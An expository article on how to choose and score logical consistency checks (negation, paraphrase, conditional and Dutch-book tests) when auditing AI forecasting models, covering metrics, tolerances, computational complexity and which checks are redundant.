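# Choosing which logical relations to test when auditing a model's consistency

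## What does a consistency audit test, and why can it not test everything?

A consistency audit asks an AI model logically related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. It needs no answer key, so it is useful for forecasts, whose outcomes are not yet known, and for any other question the auditor cannot answer.

Suppose a forecasting model gives a probability of 0.40 that a candidate wins an election by at least 1% of the vote and, in a separate conversation, 0.50 that the same candidate wins by at least 5%. Every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so the larger win cannot be more likely. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show that at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong, but that the pair alone is not enough to identify which. Both are wrong if the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, but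 only the second is wrong if they are 0.40 and 0.30.

Real models make the same kind of mistake as the one in this invented example. Yuan and colleagues gave questions and their negations separately to a forecaster that combined OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search. The two probabilities should sum to one, but they missed by about 0.22 (as a root mean square). Yes/no answers can also contradict each other. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, whether a given label fits a text and, separately, whether it does not. Judged by the likelier first word of its reply, the model answered "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs. One of the two statements in each pair is true, so at least 196 answers were wrong, which can be established without knowing the right labels.

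### The terms of an audit

A *proposition* is a statement that is true or false, and the auditor puts it to the model as a question. The model's *credence* is the probability it gives to the proposition when asked. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) caution in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a credence describes the model's answer and may not reflect any settled belief inside the model. The credence also depends on how the auditor measures it, so an audit's result applies to a model combined with a particular method of measurement. In tests by Li and colleagues, the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's credences for a statement and its negation differed from one by an average of 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of the first word, and by 0.122 when they had the model write out its probability.

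A *relation* is a logical connection between propositions, such as negation, paraphrase, conjunction or implication. A *check* pairs a relation with a condition on the answers, in the form "if the questions stand in relation R, the answers must satisfy S". A *tuple* is a specific set of questions that a check applies to, such as the two election questions above. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed checks of this form for models whose answers people cannot grade. Software engineers call the general idea metamorphic testing. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies these checks to failures such as flattery, where a model's answer shifts with the user's stated opinion but each answer looks fine by itself.

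A model may give slightly different numbers when it gets the same question twice. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that giving a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next does not make a forecaster worthless. Auditors therefore set a tolerance and call a tuple a *violation* only if its answers break the condition by more than that. Paleka and colleagues set theirs at the level of inconsistency in giving an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, and use violation scores to apply the same tolerance to other checks. The *failure rate* is the share of tested tuples of one kind that are violations.

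*Consistency* means freedom from contradiction among any answers. *Coherence* is consistency among credences, meaning that a single probability distribution fits them all. Bruno de Finetti proved that credences are coherent exactly when they allow no *Dutch book*, a set of bets at the stated credences that loses money for the model whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) builds an evaluation method on this theorem. The election forecaster allows a Dutch book. A bettor buys from it, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the candidate wins by at least 1%, and sells to it, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the margin reaches 5%. The bettor gains 10 cents immediately and never has to pay out on the second ticket without also collecting on the first.

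A coherent forecaster can still be a bad one. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of someone who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. That forecaster can't be Dutch-booked but will lose a great deal of money.

Paleka and colleagues built ten checks for forecasting models. In the table, c(P) is the credence in P. In the examples, P, Q and R are the propositions that it will rain tomorrow in Boston, New York and Philadelphia, respectively.

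| Check | Condition on the credences | Example of answers that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | c(P) + c(not P) = 1 | Rain in Boston 0.6; no rain in Boston 0.6 |
| Paraphrase | c(P) = c(P′), where P′ rewords P | "Will it rain in Boston?" 0.6; "Will Boston see rain?" 0.4 |
| Consequence | c(P′) ≤ c(P), where P′ implies P | Over an inch of rain in Boston 0.3; any rain in Boston 0.2 |
| AndOr | c(P) + c(Q) = c(P or Q) + c(P and Q) | Boston 0.5; New York 0.4; at least one 0.7; both 0.4 |
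| And | max(c(P) + c(Q) − 1, 0) ≤ c(P and Q) ≤ min(c(P), c(Q)) | Boston 0.5; New York 0.4; both 0.45 |
| Or | max(c(P), c(Q)) ≤ c(P or Q) ≤ min(1, c(P) + c(Q)) | Boston 0.5; New York 0.4; at least one 0.45 |
| But | c(P or Q) = c(P) + c(Q and not P) | Boston 0.5; New York but not Boston 0.1; at least one 0.7 |
| Cond | c(P) × c(Q given P) = c(P and Q) | Boston 0.5; New York if Boston 0.8; both 0.3 |
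| CondCond | c(P) × c(Q given P) × c(R given P and Q) = c(P and Q and R) | Boston 0.5; New York if Boston 0.8; Philadelphia if both 0.5; all three 0.3 |
| ExpEvidence | c(P) = c(P given Q) × c(Q) + c(P given not Q) × (1 − c(Q)) | New York 0.4; Boston if New York 0.8; Boston if not New York 0.3; Boston 0.7 |

Some of these conditions accept a wide range of answers. With credences of 0.5 and 0.4 for rain in the two cities, the And check accepts any credence from 0 to 0.4 for rain in both, while an equation such as Cond allows only one value once the other answers are given. An audit's findings can depend on which checks the auditor picks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and they passed simple checks, such as whether probabilities add up to one, almost everywhere. But even these two models, the most coherent of the seven, violated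 the law of total probability, the rule behind ExpEvidence, by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds. These errors are small, two or three percentage points for a probability near one half, but an auditor who ran only the simple checks would miss them.

### How fast the questions multiply

Asking a model for its credences in a thousand logically independent propositions, meaning that every combination of true and false among them is possible, cannot reveal a contradiction, because some probability distribution fits any thousand numbers between 0 and 1. A contradiction can appear only when the auditor adds questions logically related to the first ones.

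Negating each of 1,000 questions adds 1,000 more. The original questions form 499,500 pairs, and an AndOr check on every pair adds 999,000 questions, because each pair needs a conjunction and a disjunction. CondCond works on triples, of which there are 166,167,000. Checking each triple in just one order adds more than 332 million questions.

Whether that is too many depends on the price. Li and colleagues paid under 8 cents for 3,360 calls to Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text. At that rate, the 999,000 AndOr questions would cost about $23 and the CondCond questions about $7,500. Andrews suggests that the combinatorial explosion, a nuisance in experiments on people, may be an advantage with language models because synthetic questions and answers can be produced cheaply in bulk. That seems right for pairs and a fast model, but slower models can cost more to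 test. Paleka and colleagues ran most of their forecasters on 500 tuples per check but could afford only 50 for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. They also paid for calls to another language model, which wrote the compound questions and verified that each tuple had its intended structure.

An audit cannot test every compound, however few resources each test takes, because the number of compounds grows too quickly as propositions are added. Three independent propositions can be true or false together in eight ways, the eight rows of a truth table. The meaning of a compound depends only on which rows make it true, so there are 2^8, or 256, compounds that differ in meaning, including one that is always true and one that is always false. Five propositions have 32 rows and about 4.3 billion such compounds.

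Andrews and Sarkar faced this growth with a much simpler subject, a stock's daily return. They sorted the return into four bins and asked models for the probabilities of events built from those bins. A single day has 14 such events, excluding the certain and the impossible one, and they asked about all 14. Two days have 16 possible outcomes and 65,534 events, and four days have 256 outcomes and about 10^77 events. Beyond the first day they had to select which events to ask about, and they chose simple patterns such as up on one day and down on another.

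Putting many questions into one prompt would save money but change the test. When Andrews and Sarkar listed all 14 one-day events in a single query, the incoherence of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell almost to zero. In their main experiments, they gave each question its own session, because in ordinary use different people ask a model different questions with no shared context.

### Fitting one distribution to all the answers

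Even if every answer were free, the auditor would face a second obstacle in checking whether several hundred related answers are coherent as a whole. They are coherent if some probability distribution fits all of them, and computer scientists call the problem of deciding this probabilistic satisfiability. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) traces the problem to George Boole in 1854 and gives a small medical example. A doctor supposes that a disease appears only in people who carry at least two of three genes, and surveys find each gene in 60% of patients. If the doctor is right, patients carry at least two of the genes on average, but the survey figures add up to an average of only 1.8. No distribution therefore fits both the hypothesis and the surveys. Checking the genes two at a time would miss this conflict, because for any two genes the hypothesis requires only that every patient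 carry at least one, which is possible when each gene appears in 60% of patients.

The general method is to list every row of the truth table and look for weights on the rows. The weights must be zero or more and add up to one, and for each proposition, the weights of the rows where it is true must add up to the model's credence in it. There are eight weights to find with three genes, but 2^1000, a number with 302 digits, with a thousand independent propositions.

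A cleverer method can sometimes avoid writing down every row, but Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether any distribution fits a set of credences is NP-complete. Although a computer can quickly verify a solution to an NP-complete problem, nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and such a method for one of these problems could be used to solve all of them quickly. Verification is quick here because, if any distribution fits m credences, then one with weight on at most m + 1 rows also fits them, and the auditor need only check those rows.

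Georgakopoulos and colleagues showed that testing coherence is NP-complete even when each compound joins at most two propositions or their negations with "or". Ordinary satisfiability, which uses plain true and false in place of probabilities, is easy in that case. Their proof starts from map colouring, where the task is to give each region one of three colours so that no neighbours match. For every region they write three propositions, one per colour, each with probability 1/3. They then make it certain that no region has two colours and that no neighbours share one. Any distribution that fits must put weight on a row in which every region has exactly one colour, and that row is a legal colouring. Conversely, rotating the colours of a legal colouring gives three versions of it, and giving each version a weight of 1/3 produces a distribution that fits. A fast general test of coherence would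 therefore provide a fast way to three-colour any map, and no such method is known.

Conditional credences need not make the problem harder. If the model gives 0.8 for New York rain given Boston rain, the weights for rain in both cities must add up to 0.8 times the total weight for rain in Boston, which is still a linear condition. If the conditions can multiply unknown probabilities together, the problem moves up to the class of the existential theory of the reals, which is thought to be harder. *Probabilistic and Causal Satisfiability* (2025) reports this result and credits it to Mossé and colleagues.

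NP-completeness describes the worst case, which an auditor can often avoid. The linear program that Andrews proposes takes time polynomial in the number of events and the number of distinct outcomes, so the difficulty depends on how many outcomes the questions distinguish. A thousand questions about one election margin (at least 1%, at least 1.1%, and so on) distinguish only 1,001 outcomes, and a computer can easily check whether the answers are coherent. A few dozen questions about unrelated events, tied together by conjunctions, can be far harder to check. The difficulty of judging the answers together therefore depends on how the questions are logically connected, whereas the work of asking them grows with their number.

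### Estimating a rate or finding the worst cases

An auditor must choose which relations to test, and the choice depends on what the audit is for. Some audits estimate how often a model contradicts itself, while others look for its worst contradictions so that someone can fix them or decide not to rely on the model.

Fluri and colleagues both estimated a failure rate and searched for failures in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. On a board without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the position doesn't change who should win, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. In 200,000 randomly generated positions, the evaluation moved by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.09% of cases. This is an estimate for positions generated that way. The researchers then used a genetic algorithm instead of random generation, repeatedly altering positions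 to make the disagreement larger, and found up to nine times as many failures. The larger count doesn't measure how often Leela's evaluations are inconsistent, because the algorithm was designed to find positions where they are. Random sampling is less effective at finding failures, since a sample of a thousand positions would have turned up about one of that size.

Estimating a failure rate requires a stated population of tuples and a random sample from it. Filtering the tuples is allowed, but it changes the population. Paleka and colleagues had a language model score 2,000 candidate combinations of questions by how relevant the questions were to one another, and kept the top 200 for each check that combines questions. They did this to avoid odd combinations, such as SpaceX's valuation given Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Their failure rates therefore apply only to related questions, which are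 probably the ones that matter to users, and not to all possible combinations.

A search for the worst cases doesn't need random sampling and can use any hint, including the failures it has already found. One genuine violation shows that the model is inconsistent, but Fluri and colleagues observe that proving it consistent is infeasible for most properties. An auditor who wants both a failure rate and a list of bad failures has to keep the two sets of tuples separate, because mixing even a few violations from the search into the random sample would inflate the rate by an amount no one could later determine.

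## How is the size of an inconsistency measured?

To compare a model's consistency on negation and on conditional probability, an auditor needs a measure of size that means the same thing for both. Fluri and colleagues had no such measure in 2023. They scored negation by how far the credences in a statement and its negation were from summing to one. For Bayes' rule, which requires c(A given B) × c(B) = c(B given A) × c(A), they took the square root of the difference between the two sides. They counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations, which GPT-4 showed on 10.9% of negation pairs and 58.8% of Bayes' rule tuples. But because of the square root, a difference of 0.04 was enough to reach 0.2 under Bayes' rule, while negation required a difference of 0.2. These percentages therefore can't establish that GPT-4 was worse at Bayes' rule, though it may well have been.

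### The simple gap

The obvious measure for negation is the gap |c(P) + c(not P) − 1|, but Paleka and colleagues object that equal gaps should not always count as equally bad. A model that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its opposite has a gap of 0.1, and so does a model that gives 0.89 and 0.01. The first model's answers imply probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 for the event. The second model's answers imply probabilities of 0.11 and 0.01 that the event won't happen, so anyone using them to price insurance against the event not happening would get two prices that differ elevenfold.

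### Profit against a market maker

Paleka and colleagues instead measure the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. They treat the model's credences as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker, which moves its prices as people trade, because a bookmaker with fixed prices would lose without limit to a trader who kept repeating the same winning bets. A trader who moves the price of a statement from q to p earns ln p − ln q dollars if the statement is true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it is false.

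Write a for c(P) and b for c(not P). The trader moves the price of P to some p and the price of not-P to 1 − p, so that the two add up to one. The total profit on both statements is then

- ln[p² / (a(1 − b))] if P is true,
- ln[(1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)] if P is false.

Raising p increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the worse of the two is as good as possible where they are equal. That happens when

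p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b),

and putting this p back into either line gives the guaranteed profit:

V = −2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the two square roots are 0.4472 and 0.5477. They sum to 0.9949, so V is about 0.010, or one cent, which the trader gets by setting p near 0.45. For answers of 0.89 and 0.01, the roots are 0.9387 and 0.0332. They sum to 0.9718, so V is about 0.057, more than five times as large.

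The same construction works for the other checks. For a paraphrase, the second credence replaces 1 − b. For a conditional question, the market maker cancels the bets if the condition turns out false. In the Cond example from the rain table, where 0.5 × 0.8 should equal 0.3, the profit is 0.011, about the same as for the negation pair of 0.5 and 0.6. Most of the other checks have no convenient formula, and Paleka and colleagues solve them numerically. Every check gives a profit in the same units, so an auditor can compare the results or add them up.

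Logic does not require the extra weight on errors near 0 and 1, which comes from the logarithm. The Brier score, another common way of scoring forecasts, is the squared difference between a credence and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecaster can remove the gap by replacing c(P) with the average of c(P) and 1 − c(not P) and adjusting c(not P) to match. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (Imel and Qi, 2026) shows that this lowers the Brier score, averaged over the two questions, by exactly a quarter of the squared gap, whatever the outcome. By that standard, the two pairs are equally bad. The logarithmic version seems the better choice for an audit of rare risks, but an auditor whose users care only about differences in percentage points could defend the simple gap.

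### Standard deviations from a sampling forecaster

Paleka and colleagues' second measure, the frequentist metric, starts from an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world n times and reports the share of runs in which an event happens. Even with a perfect simulator, its answers to a question and its negation would not sum to exactly one, because each answer has its own sampling error. If an event's true probability is t, the variance of the reported share is t(1 − t)/n. The metric divides the model's gap by the spread that such a forecaster would show, using the model's own credences in place of the unknown true probabilities:

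v = |a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001).

The 0.001 prevents division by zero. Multiplying v by √n gives the number of standard deviations. Paleka and colleagues chose n = 400 and a limit of 2.58 standard deviations, so any v above 0.129 counts as a violation. The pair 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.143, or 2.9 standard deviations, and the pair 0.89 and 0.01 scores 0.303, or 6.1. These figures do not show how unlikely it is that the tested model's gap is due to chance, because the 400 only sets how strict the test is and was not estimated from a real model's answers.

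The choice between the two metrics can change which relation a model appears to violate more often. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-mini violated Negation on 58% of tuples by the arbitrage metric and 61% by the frequentist one. It violated ExpEvidence on 47% by the arbitrage metric and 69% by the frequentist one.

### The largest Dutch book over a set of events

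Both metrics score one tuple at a time. Andrews proposed a linear program that scores a whole set of events together, and Andrews and Sarkar applied it to forecasts of stock returns. The program chooses a stake for each event to maximise the profit in the worst outcome, while the sizes of the stakes add up to at most one. If the model gives event i a credence of p_i, a stake of b_i on that event gains b_i(1 − p_i) if it happens and loses b_i × p_i if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against the event. The result is the guaranteed profit per unit staked, which is zero exactly when the credences are coherent.

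In one example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return, measured in standard deviations, would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. The bettor buys a third of a unit of each part for a total of 0.2611 and sells a third of a unit of the whole for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, so the bettor keeps the difference of about 0.011.

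This profit equals the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, measured as the largest change to any single credence. Raising each part by 0.011 and lowering the whole by 0.011 makes the three answers coherent, and no smaller change would. The profit can't exceed the distance because nobody can guarantee a profit at coherent prices, and if every price is within d of a coherent one, a bettor with one unit to stake can gain at most d from the differences. Andrews and Sarkar use the minimax theorem to prove that the best bets always reach this limit.

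The table applies the four measures to several sets of answers.

| Answers | Gap | Arbitrage profit | Frequentist score | Linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 0.5; opposite 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 | 0.050 |
| Event 0.89; opposite 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 | 0.050 |
| Event 1; opposite 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.005 |
| Parts 0.4000 and 0.3833; whole 0.8167 | 0.033 | 0.0009 | 0.042 | 0.011 |

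Like the simple gap, the linear program scores the first two pairs equally. It also divides a gap among the answers involved, so a gap of 0.1 typically scores 0.05 with two answers and 0.033 with three. Its strength is that it uses everything the answers imply together. But adding events to a set never lowers the score, so two models' scores are comparable only if both answered the same questions.

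### How the tolerance sets the failure rate

A tolerance of 0.01 means different things on different scales. The stock-return example above exceeds 0.01 on the linear program's scale, but its arbitrage profit is less than a tenth of the 0.01 that Paleka and colleagues allow. The third row of the table counts as a violation under their arbitrage metric but not under their frequentist one.

Even on a single scale, the failure rate depends heavily on the cut-off. Andrews and Sarkar tested GPT-OSS-120B on 100 combinations of a stock and a date. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.1% of the stake in 48 of them, at least 0.5% in 15 and at least 1% in 6. An auditor could therefore report a failure rate of 48% with the lowest cut-off or 6% with the highest, using the same answers.

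Changing the tolerance can also reverse the ranking of relations by failure rate. Fluri and colleagues tested a version of Stockfish, another chess program, that evaluates positions with a neural network. They checked whether its evaluation stayed nearly the same after it played its own recommended move, and whether it stayed the same after they rotated or mirrored a suitable board. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the scale from −1 to 1, the recommended-move check failed on 25.6% of positions and the board check on 7.5%. With a tolerance of 0.5, the rates were 1.1% and 1.8%. Some of the small changes after a recommended move are legitimate, because each move leaves a little less uncertainty about the result.

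The tolerance should be no smaller than the inconsistency that rounding alone can produce. Andrews and Sarkar asked for credences to four decimal places, so rounding could shift each one by at most 0.00005 and create a guaranteed profit of at most the same amount. If a model answers in whole percentages, rounding alone could create a guaranteed profit of up to 0.005. No single tolerance is right for every purpose, so an audit should report failure rates at several.

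### Separating randomness from inconsistency

A model that gives different answers to the same question will also appear to contradict itself on related questions. To measure this effect, Fluri and colleagues reran their paraphrase test, asking a question four times in the same wording instead of once in each of four wordings. Randomness accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations. The number of repeats has to match the number of wordings, because the spread between the highest and lowest answers tends to grow as answers are added.

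Imel and Qi distinguish the gap between average answers from the average gap between single answers. Suppose a model answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance, independently for a statement and its opposite. Both answers average 0.5, which is consistent because the averages sum to 1. But single pairs of answers sum to 0.4, 1.0 or 1.6, which differ from 1 by 0.3 on average. The first gap measures whether the model is inconsistent on average, and the second measures how much inconsistency a user should expect when asking each question once.

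They measured both gaps with 80 repeats of each question, using pairs such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue" where one of the two had to be true. When the prompt included evidence about the outcome, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, had a gap of 0.168 between averages and an average gap of 0.184 between single answers. Almost all of the inconsistency remained after averaging. With only a few repeats, the gap between averages is too high, because leftover noise counts as a positive gap whether it raises or lowers the difference.

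Repeating the question does not control for sensitivity to wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested changes to prompts from a medical data set, such as rewriting them in an uncertain or colourful style. Of 14 results that exceeded the model's own randomness, 12 were indistinguishable from the effect of an ordinary paraphrase. Negating a question also changes its wording, so part of the measured gap may come from the wording rather than the negation. In three small open models, Imel and Qi found that the gap between complementary statements was two to ten times the change produced by a paraphrase.

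### What yes/no answers lose

Yes/no answers can show that a model contradicts itself, but not by how much. If a model says "yes" whenever its credence is above one half, credences of 0.95 and 0.55 in two wordings of one question both become "yes", while credences of 0.51 and 0.49 become a contradiction. When Fluri and colleagues paraphrased randomly chosen facts in human rights cases, their legal model's verdict changed only where its original probability was close to 50%. In a separate test, there were 78 cases out of 1,560 in which GPT-3.5-turbo denied a suspect bail but granted it after the researchers made the criminal record worse. This count of contradictions doesn't show whether the model was unsure or was confident both times.

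Coherent credences can produce contradictory yes/no answers. A model that gives 0.6 to rain in Boston, 0.6 to rain in New York and 0.3 to rain in both would answer "yes", "yes" and "no", and at least one of those answers must be wrong.

### Uninformative answers that pass

A model can also score well by giving uninformative answers. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to everything passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. It also passes Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. Answering 100% to everything fails only Negation and But. No constant answer passes both checks, because only 50% passes Negation and only 0% passes But.

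A model can pass all ten checks with answers that are coherent but uninformative and require no knowledge of the world. It could treat every basic event as an independent fair coin, giving a probability of 0.5 to each event, 0.25 to both of any two events happening, and 0.75 to at least one of the two happening. It could also be certain of a single imagined future, like a forecaster who expects every stock price to rise by exactly 150%.

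Near-certain answers distort real audits too. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured the confidence of Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open reasoning model, in three ways. They asked the model how likely its answer was to be correct, and its stated confidence was nearly always close to certainty. They also asked it whether the answer was true and compared the probabilities of the words "true" and "false", which were mostly extreme as well. Finally, they sampled 16 answers and counted the share that agreed. The test used two-step questions, where the model should be at least as confident about the second step, given the answer to the first, as about the whole question. The stated confidences broke this rule on 4.9% of questions and the sampled ones on 31.0%.

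The stated confidences look better here only because they are close to 1, which leaves little room for disagreement. When Matta and colleagues added up the stated confidences in different answers to the same question, the totals, which should have been 1, were off by about 5 on average. Stated confidences were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Stated confidence scored 0.559 and sampled confidence 0.825.

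An audit should therefore report a measure of informativeness, such as AUROC or the Brier score, beside its consistency score. A model that gives the same probability for every question has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always answers 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, as Imel and Qi note. Calibration, which means that events given 70% happen 70% of the time, is not enough, because Matta and colleagues show that a model can be perfectly calibrated by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. All these measures require some known outcomes, so an auditor of long-range forecasts has to include questions that are already settled. Measuring the spread of the credences requires no outcomes and would detect a model that always gives the same answer, but not one that is certain of a single imagined future.

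## Which relations make others redundant, and what do small checks miss?

A check is redundant if any model that passes certain other checks must pass it too. Several of the ten checks in the rain table are redundant if the model passes the others exactly.

The Or check, for example, follows from the And, Negation and Paraphrase checks. By De Morgan's law, "P or Q" is false exactly when P and Q are both false. The And check on not-P and not-Q requires the credence in "neither P nor Q" to be no higher than either c(not P) or c(not Q). By Negation, those two credences are 1 − c(P) and 1 − c(Q), and by Paraphrase and Negation, the credence in "neither P nor Q" is 1 − c(P or Q). So c(P or Q) must be at least as high as both c(P) and c(Q), which is the Or check's lower limit. The And check's lower limit gives the Or check's upper limit in the same way.

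CondCond follows from two Cond checks. The first requires c(P) × c(Q given P) = c(P and Q), the second requires c(P and Q) × c(R given P and Q) = c(P and Q and R), and substituting the first into the second gives CondCond. But a model can pass CondCond and still fail both Cond checks, because CondCond doesn't use c(P and Q). Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to rain in Boston, 0.8 to rain in New York if it rains in Boston, 0.5 to rain in Philadelphia if it rains in both, and 0.2 to rain in all three. It passes CondCond, since 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it also gives 0.3 to rain in both Boston and New York, it fails both Cond checks, since 0.5 × 0.8 is 0.4 rather than 0.3, and 0.3 × 0.5 is 0.15 rather than 0.2.

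The table lists these derivations and a few others. Its last column gives an upper limit on the simple gap in the derived check when each check used to derive it is off by at most e.

| Derived check | Follows from | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Or | And, Paraphrase, three Negations | 5e |
| Or | And, AndOr | 2e |
| Consequence | And, Paraphrase | 2e |
| AndOr | two Buts | 2e |
| CondCond | two Conds | 2e |
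| ExpEvidence | two Conds, But, Negation | 4e |

Skipping a redundant check does not always save questions. Running the Or check directly takes three answers, while deriving it by De Morgan's law takes seven. Deriving it from And and AndOr is more useful, because an auditor who runs AndOr already has all the answers that And and Or require.

With a chain of deadlines, too, getting the answers costs money but comparing them is free. Suppose an auditor asks a model how likely a bridge is to open by the end of January, by the end of February, and so on for 20 months. The model's credence should never fall from one deadline to a later one. There are 190 pairs of deadlines, but if all 19 neighbouring pairs are in order, so are the other 171. Comparing every pair requires no more than the same 20 answers, so the auditor might as well do it.

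These derivations also depend on the model passing the checks they start from. In tests by Paleka and colleagues, o1-mini violated And on 24% of tuples from forecasting websites and Or on 48%, by the arbitrage metric. It also violated Negation on more than half of the tuples, so its And results gave little information about Or.

### How small errors add up

When checks allow a tolerance, a model can pass several of them and still fail another that follows from them. Suppose the tolerance is e = 0.03 and a model gives probabilities of 0.5 to P, 0.8 to Q given P, and 0.9 to R given both. The product for "P and Q" is 0.40, so the model can answer 0.43 and still pass Cond. Multiplying 0.43 by 0.9 gives 0.387, so it can answer 0.417 for all three and pass Cond again. But the product of the three original probabilities is 0.36, so the CondCond answer is off by 0.057, nearly twice the tolerance.

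In general, the early error is multiplied by c(R given P and Q) before the new error is added, so the total is at most e × (1 + c(R given P and Q)). It reaches 2e only if R is certain given P and Q. In a longer chain where every conditional credence is 0.5, the total stays within 2e however many steps there are. If the conditional credences are close to one, the total can grow by almost e at each step, so long chains of near-certain steps need the most attention.

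Comparisons have no such shrinking factor. Suppose the credence that the bridge will be open falls by 0.01 with each later deadline, from 0.50 in the first month to 0.31 in the twentieth. Each neighbouring pair has an arbitrage profit of about 0.0001, a hundredth of the limit Paleka and colleagues use. The first and last answers have a profit of 0.038, almost four times the limit. For small gaps, the profit grows roughly with the square of the gap, so a gap 19 times as wide gives about 361 times the profit.

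Credences can drift across paraphrases in the same way. Values of 0.50, 0.59 and 0.68 for three successive rewordings pass both neighbouring checks, with profits of 0.008 and 0.009, but comparing the first with the last gives a profit of 0.034. Paleka and colleagues describe a related problem in repairing a forecaster. Suppose it gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. Replacing each of the first two answers with a compromise between it and the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which are as far apart as before.

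The arrangement of the comparisons matters more here than their number. If an auditor compares 20 wordings in a chain, the ends may differ by 19e without any violation. If the auditor instead compares each of the other 19 with the original wording, no two can differ by more than 2e, and the number of comparisons is the same. With all the answers in hand, it is better still to score the group as a whole. Paleka and colleagues extend their profit formula to n paraphrases with credences p₁ to pₙ:

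V = −n ln[(p₁ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) + ((1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ))^(1/n)].

For the three wordings above, V is again 0.034.

Logical arguments accumulate error too. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, gives a limit for an argument in which each of n steps uses the previous conclusion and up to m further premises. If every further premise has a credence of at least 1 − ε and every step passes with tolerance δ, then

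1 − c(conclusion) ≤ 1 − c(starting point) + n(mε + δ).

Uncertainty accumulates over a chain of inferences, a classical result that Dragonevskiy credits to Adams and Suppes, and allowing a tolerance at each step adds to it. Suppose the starting point has a credence of 0.99, and each of ten steps adds a premise with a credence of 0.99 and allows a tolerance of 0.01. The final conclusion may then have a credence as low as 0.79. Of the 0.21 of doubt, 0.11 is legitimate, because each of the eleven premises has a 0.01 chance of being false. The other 0.10 comes from the tolerances.

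A direct check of the conclusion against all eleven premises, with the same tolerance of 0.01, would reject anything below 0.88. It needs only 12 answers, rather than the 21 needed for the step-by-step version, but it can't show which step went wrong. An auditor who suspects drift should run this kind of check first and ask for the intermediate steps only if it fails.

### Three events that pass every pairwise check

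As in the earlier example of the three disease genes, pairwise checks can miss a contradiction even when the tolerance is zero. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to each of three events A, B and C, and 0 to each of "A and B", "A and C" and "B and C". Every pair passes the And check, which allows any credence from 0 to 0.5 for the conjunction. But if no two of the events can occur together, their probabilities can sum to at most 1, and here they sum to 1.5.

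Taken alone, the answers about A and B mean that exactly one of the two happens, and the same is true for A and C and for B and C. But each event either happens or doesn't, so at least two of the three must turn out the same way, and the three claims can't all be true. Similarly, if a forecaster gives each of three candidates a 50% chance of winning an election with one winner, any two of those forecasts are consistent, but the three add up to 150%.

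A bettor can exploit this by selling a sixth of a unit of each event and buying a sixth of a unit of each conjunction, so that the stakes add up to one. The sales bring in 3 × 1/6 × 0.5 = 1/4, and the conjunctions, priced at 0, cost nothing.

| Events that happen | Bettor pays on events | Bettor collects on conjunctions | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| One | 1/6 | 0 | 1/12 |
| Two | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
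| Three | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The guaranteed profit is therefore 1/12 per unit staked. The nearest coherent credences are 5/12 for each event and 1/12 for each conjunction, which change every answer by 1/12. They come from a distribution that gives each event a 1/4 chance of happening alone and each pair a 1/12 chance of happening without the third event. No coherent credences are closer, because the largest guaranteed profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent answers.

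All ten checks from the rain table pass if P, Q and R stand for A, B and C and the model answers the remaining compounds accordingly. Only CondCond involves three events, and here it requires only that 0.5 × 0 × c(C given A and B) equal the model's credence that all three occur together, which is 0.

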